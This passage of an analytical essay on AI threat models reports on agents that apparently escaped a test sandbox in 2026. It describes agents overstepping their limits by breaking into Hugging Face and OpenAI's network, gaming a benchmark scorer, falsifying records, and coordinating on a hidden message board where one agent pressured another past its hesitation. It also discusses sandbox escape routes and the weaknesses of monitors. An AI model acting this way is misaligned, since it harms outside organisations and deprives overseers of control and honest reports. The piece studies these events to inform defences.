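The main problem with the conclusion is that it recommends waiting for a first case. That makes sense when the first case does little harm. A company that misses a new kind of phishing page, for example, loses some passwords and updates its filter. But if the first case could be a catastrophe, the evidence arrives too late to be useful.

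A clean record also proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose an event has the same probability $p$ every year. The chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

The upper bound on $p$ is about 10% a year after thirty years without an incident, but 63% after only three. Agents that can work unsupervised for hours are only a few years old, so even if no incidents had been recorded, that would have been weak evidence about their risk. The formula also assumes that $p$ stays constant, but $p$ probably rises as agents become more capable.

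The realist can reasonably object that this argument would justify any expense if the imagined loss were large enough. The Dagstuhl group on attack surfaces suggested scoring risks by combining likelihood with severity. If the two are multiplied, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion euros scores the same as the certain loss of a million, and nobody can check the one-in-a-million estimate.

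The way out is for researchers to gather evidence on the parts of the threat they can test before any disaster. They can measure whether a system can break into a computer, and whether it ever does so without being told to. In the summer of 2026, such tests produced real cases, though not in the way the testers intended.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but it could fetch software from a package server that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out through this server, though nobody had told them to attack anything beyond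 their assigned programs.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Ordinary security measure that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave each other messages on the package server and reach the internet through it. An internal team notices some of this late in the month | Pass the report on to the people who handle incidents |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server. The security team rebuilds it, which happens to erase the messages | Find out why it crashed before resuming tests |
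| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents set up a new message board and regain internet access | Don't let isolated machines share a server |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login credentials that were public on the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Watch outgoing traffic |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain administrator access to a research cluster | Keep research systems separate |
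| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to stop the tests | This measure worked, eleven days after the new board appeared |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators were two people from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of those active on the board at the time.

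Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents soon found a trick for computing the hidden strings, but they had read the benchmark's public paper and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the strings in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score. A human attacker with so little to gain would have stopped, and a threat model based on attackers' costs and benefits would have ruled the attack out.

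The agents also influenced one another. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that Hugging Face was an outside company and that it should not do unauthorised harm, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. This closely resembles an indirect prompt injection, except that no person wrote the text. Other agents left the board because the activity was unethical, and a few interfered with the transfer of private data.

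These accounts have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. The accounts of the events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network rely on OpenAI's own statements.

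Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model had placed malicious software on a public index of Python packages, and it ran on 15 systems. Because of the misconfiguration, the breaches are weaker evidence that models will work their way around a barrier, but they do show that a model can harm strangers when nobody involved wants it to.

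### A new kind of attacker or poor containment

OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and attributes it to misaligned behaviour as well as missing safeguards. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, used the same phrase on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last warning people get. On this reading, a threat that critics could call speculative has now occurred.

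The other reading is that the story is about a badly guarded test. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several signs of trouble. Holz took a similar position in an interview with *Der Spiegel*, which the news agency dts relayed in *IT-Sicherheitsexperte warnt vor hackenden KI-Modellen*. He called this degree of autonomy new, but said that OpenAI's team should have noticed the unusual traffic to other websites much sooner. In his view, people can control AI technically, but doing so takes more care than OpenAI showed.

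Most of the facts about prevention support Holz. Every row of the timeline includes a measure that security practitioners would recognise, and several are decades old. OpenAI had left out most of the safeguards that protect its public products. In a later test, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

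A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough here. If it had applied equally to every agent on the board, 12 of the 1,200 would have remained, and it took only one to start the board. When so many agents run at once, at least one is likely to show a rare behaviour, and the board then spreads it to agents that would not have started it.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim needs some caution because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, and a detector tuned on an attack will usually detect that attack. Arp and colleagues called this problem data snooping. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues that spotting misbehaviour in one agent's record is much easier than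 raising useful alarms across millions of records. The intrusion detector had the same problem when its ten true alarms a day were lost among a thousand false ones. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. A thousand such alerts a day would constantly interrupt work, so the rule depends on a very low rate of false alarms.

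Containment also can't explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the system and communicate with other agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour. Under the same conditions, some agents attacked and others refused. Effective containment would have stopped them all, but a developer who wants fewer agents to attempt escape has to change the training, and security practice has no standard procedure for that.

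The two readings are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. Holz is right about what would have stopped the attack, and the safety researchers are right that the threat model was missing an attacker, which helps explain why OpenAI didn't take the ordinary measures. Analysts who run malware in a sandbox expect it to try to escape, so they treat any sign of outside contact as an emergency. OpenAI's staff saw such signs in late May, and nobody connected them with the outage in July. A laboratory that lists its own models among the possible sources of attack has a reason to make that connection.

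However, the cases support only part of what frontier safety researchers worry about. They show agents doing serious harm by forbidden means to pass a test, but not a system with lasting aims of its own that it hides from its developers. Agents did try to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification. But wherever the agents' reasoning explained this, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not a human. Fortune reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. The nearest thing to an independent aim is OpenAI's observation that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group.

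Premise 3 of the realist argument no longer holds as stated, because AI systems have now attacked companies on their own. It still holds for the hidden, long-term adversary, so the case for defences against that adversary has to rest on abilities and trends. Investigators could narrow this gap in the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances. Regulators may not be able to demand this, as Küsters thinks the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act because the law exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

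Apart from Holz, German security researchers have said little in public about which reading is right. In November, the technology magazine t3n was still asking in *Agentische KI* (2026) whether the hack was sloppiness or a new threat. Rieck's group added two projects to its list late in the year, and in both the attackers or contestants are people. In one of them, CYBERAIT, run jointly with Holz's institute, teams will compete for two years using AI systems that search for software flaws. The organisers promise uniform and reproducible conditions, but after July 2026 they will also need a plan in case a contestant's system starts looking for flaws outside the competition.
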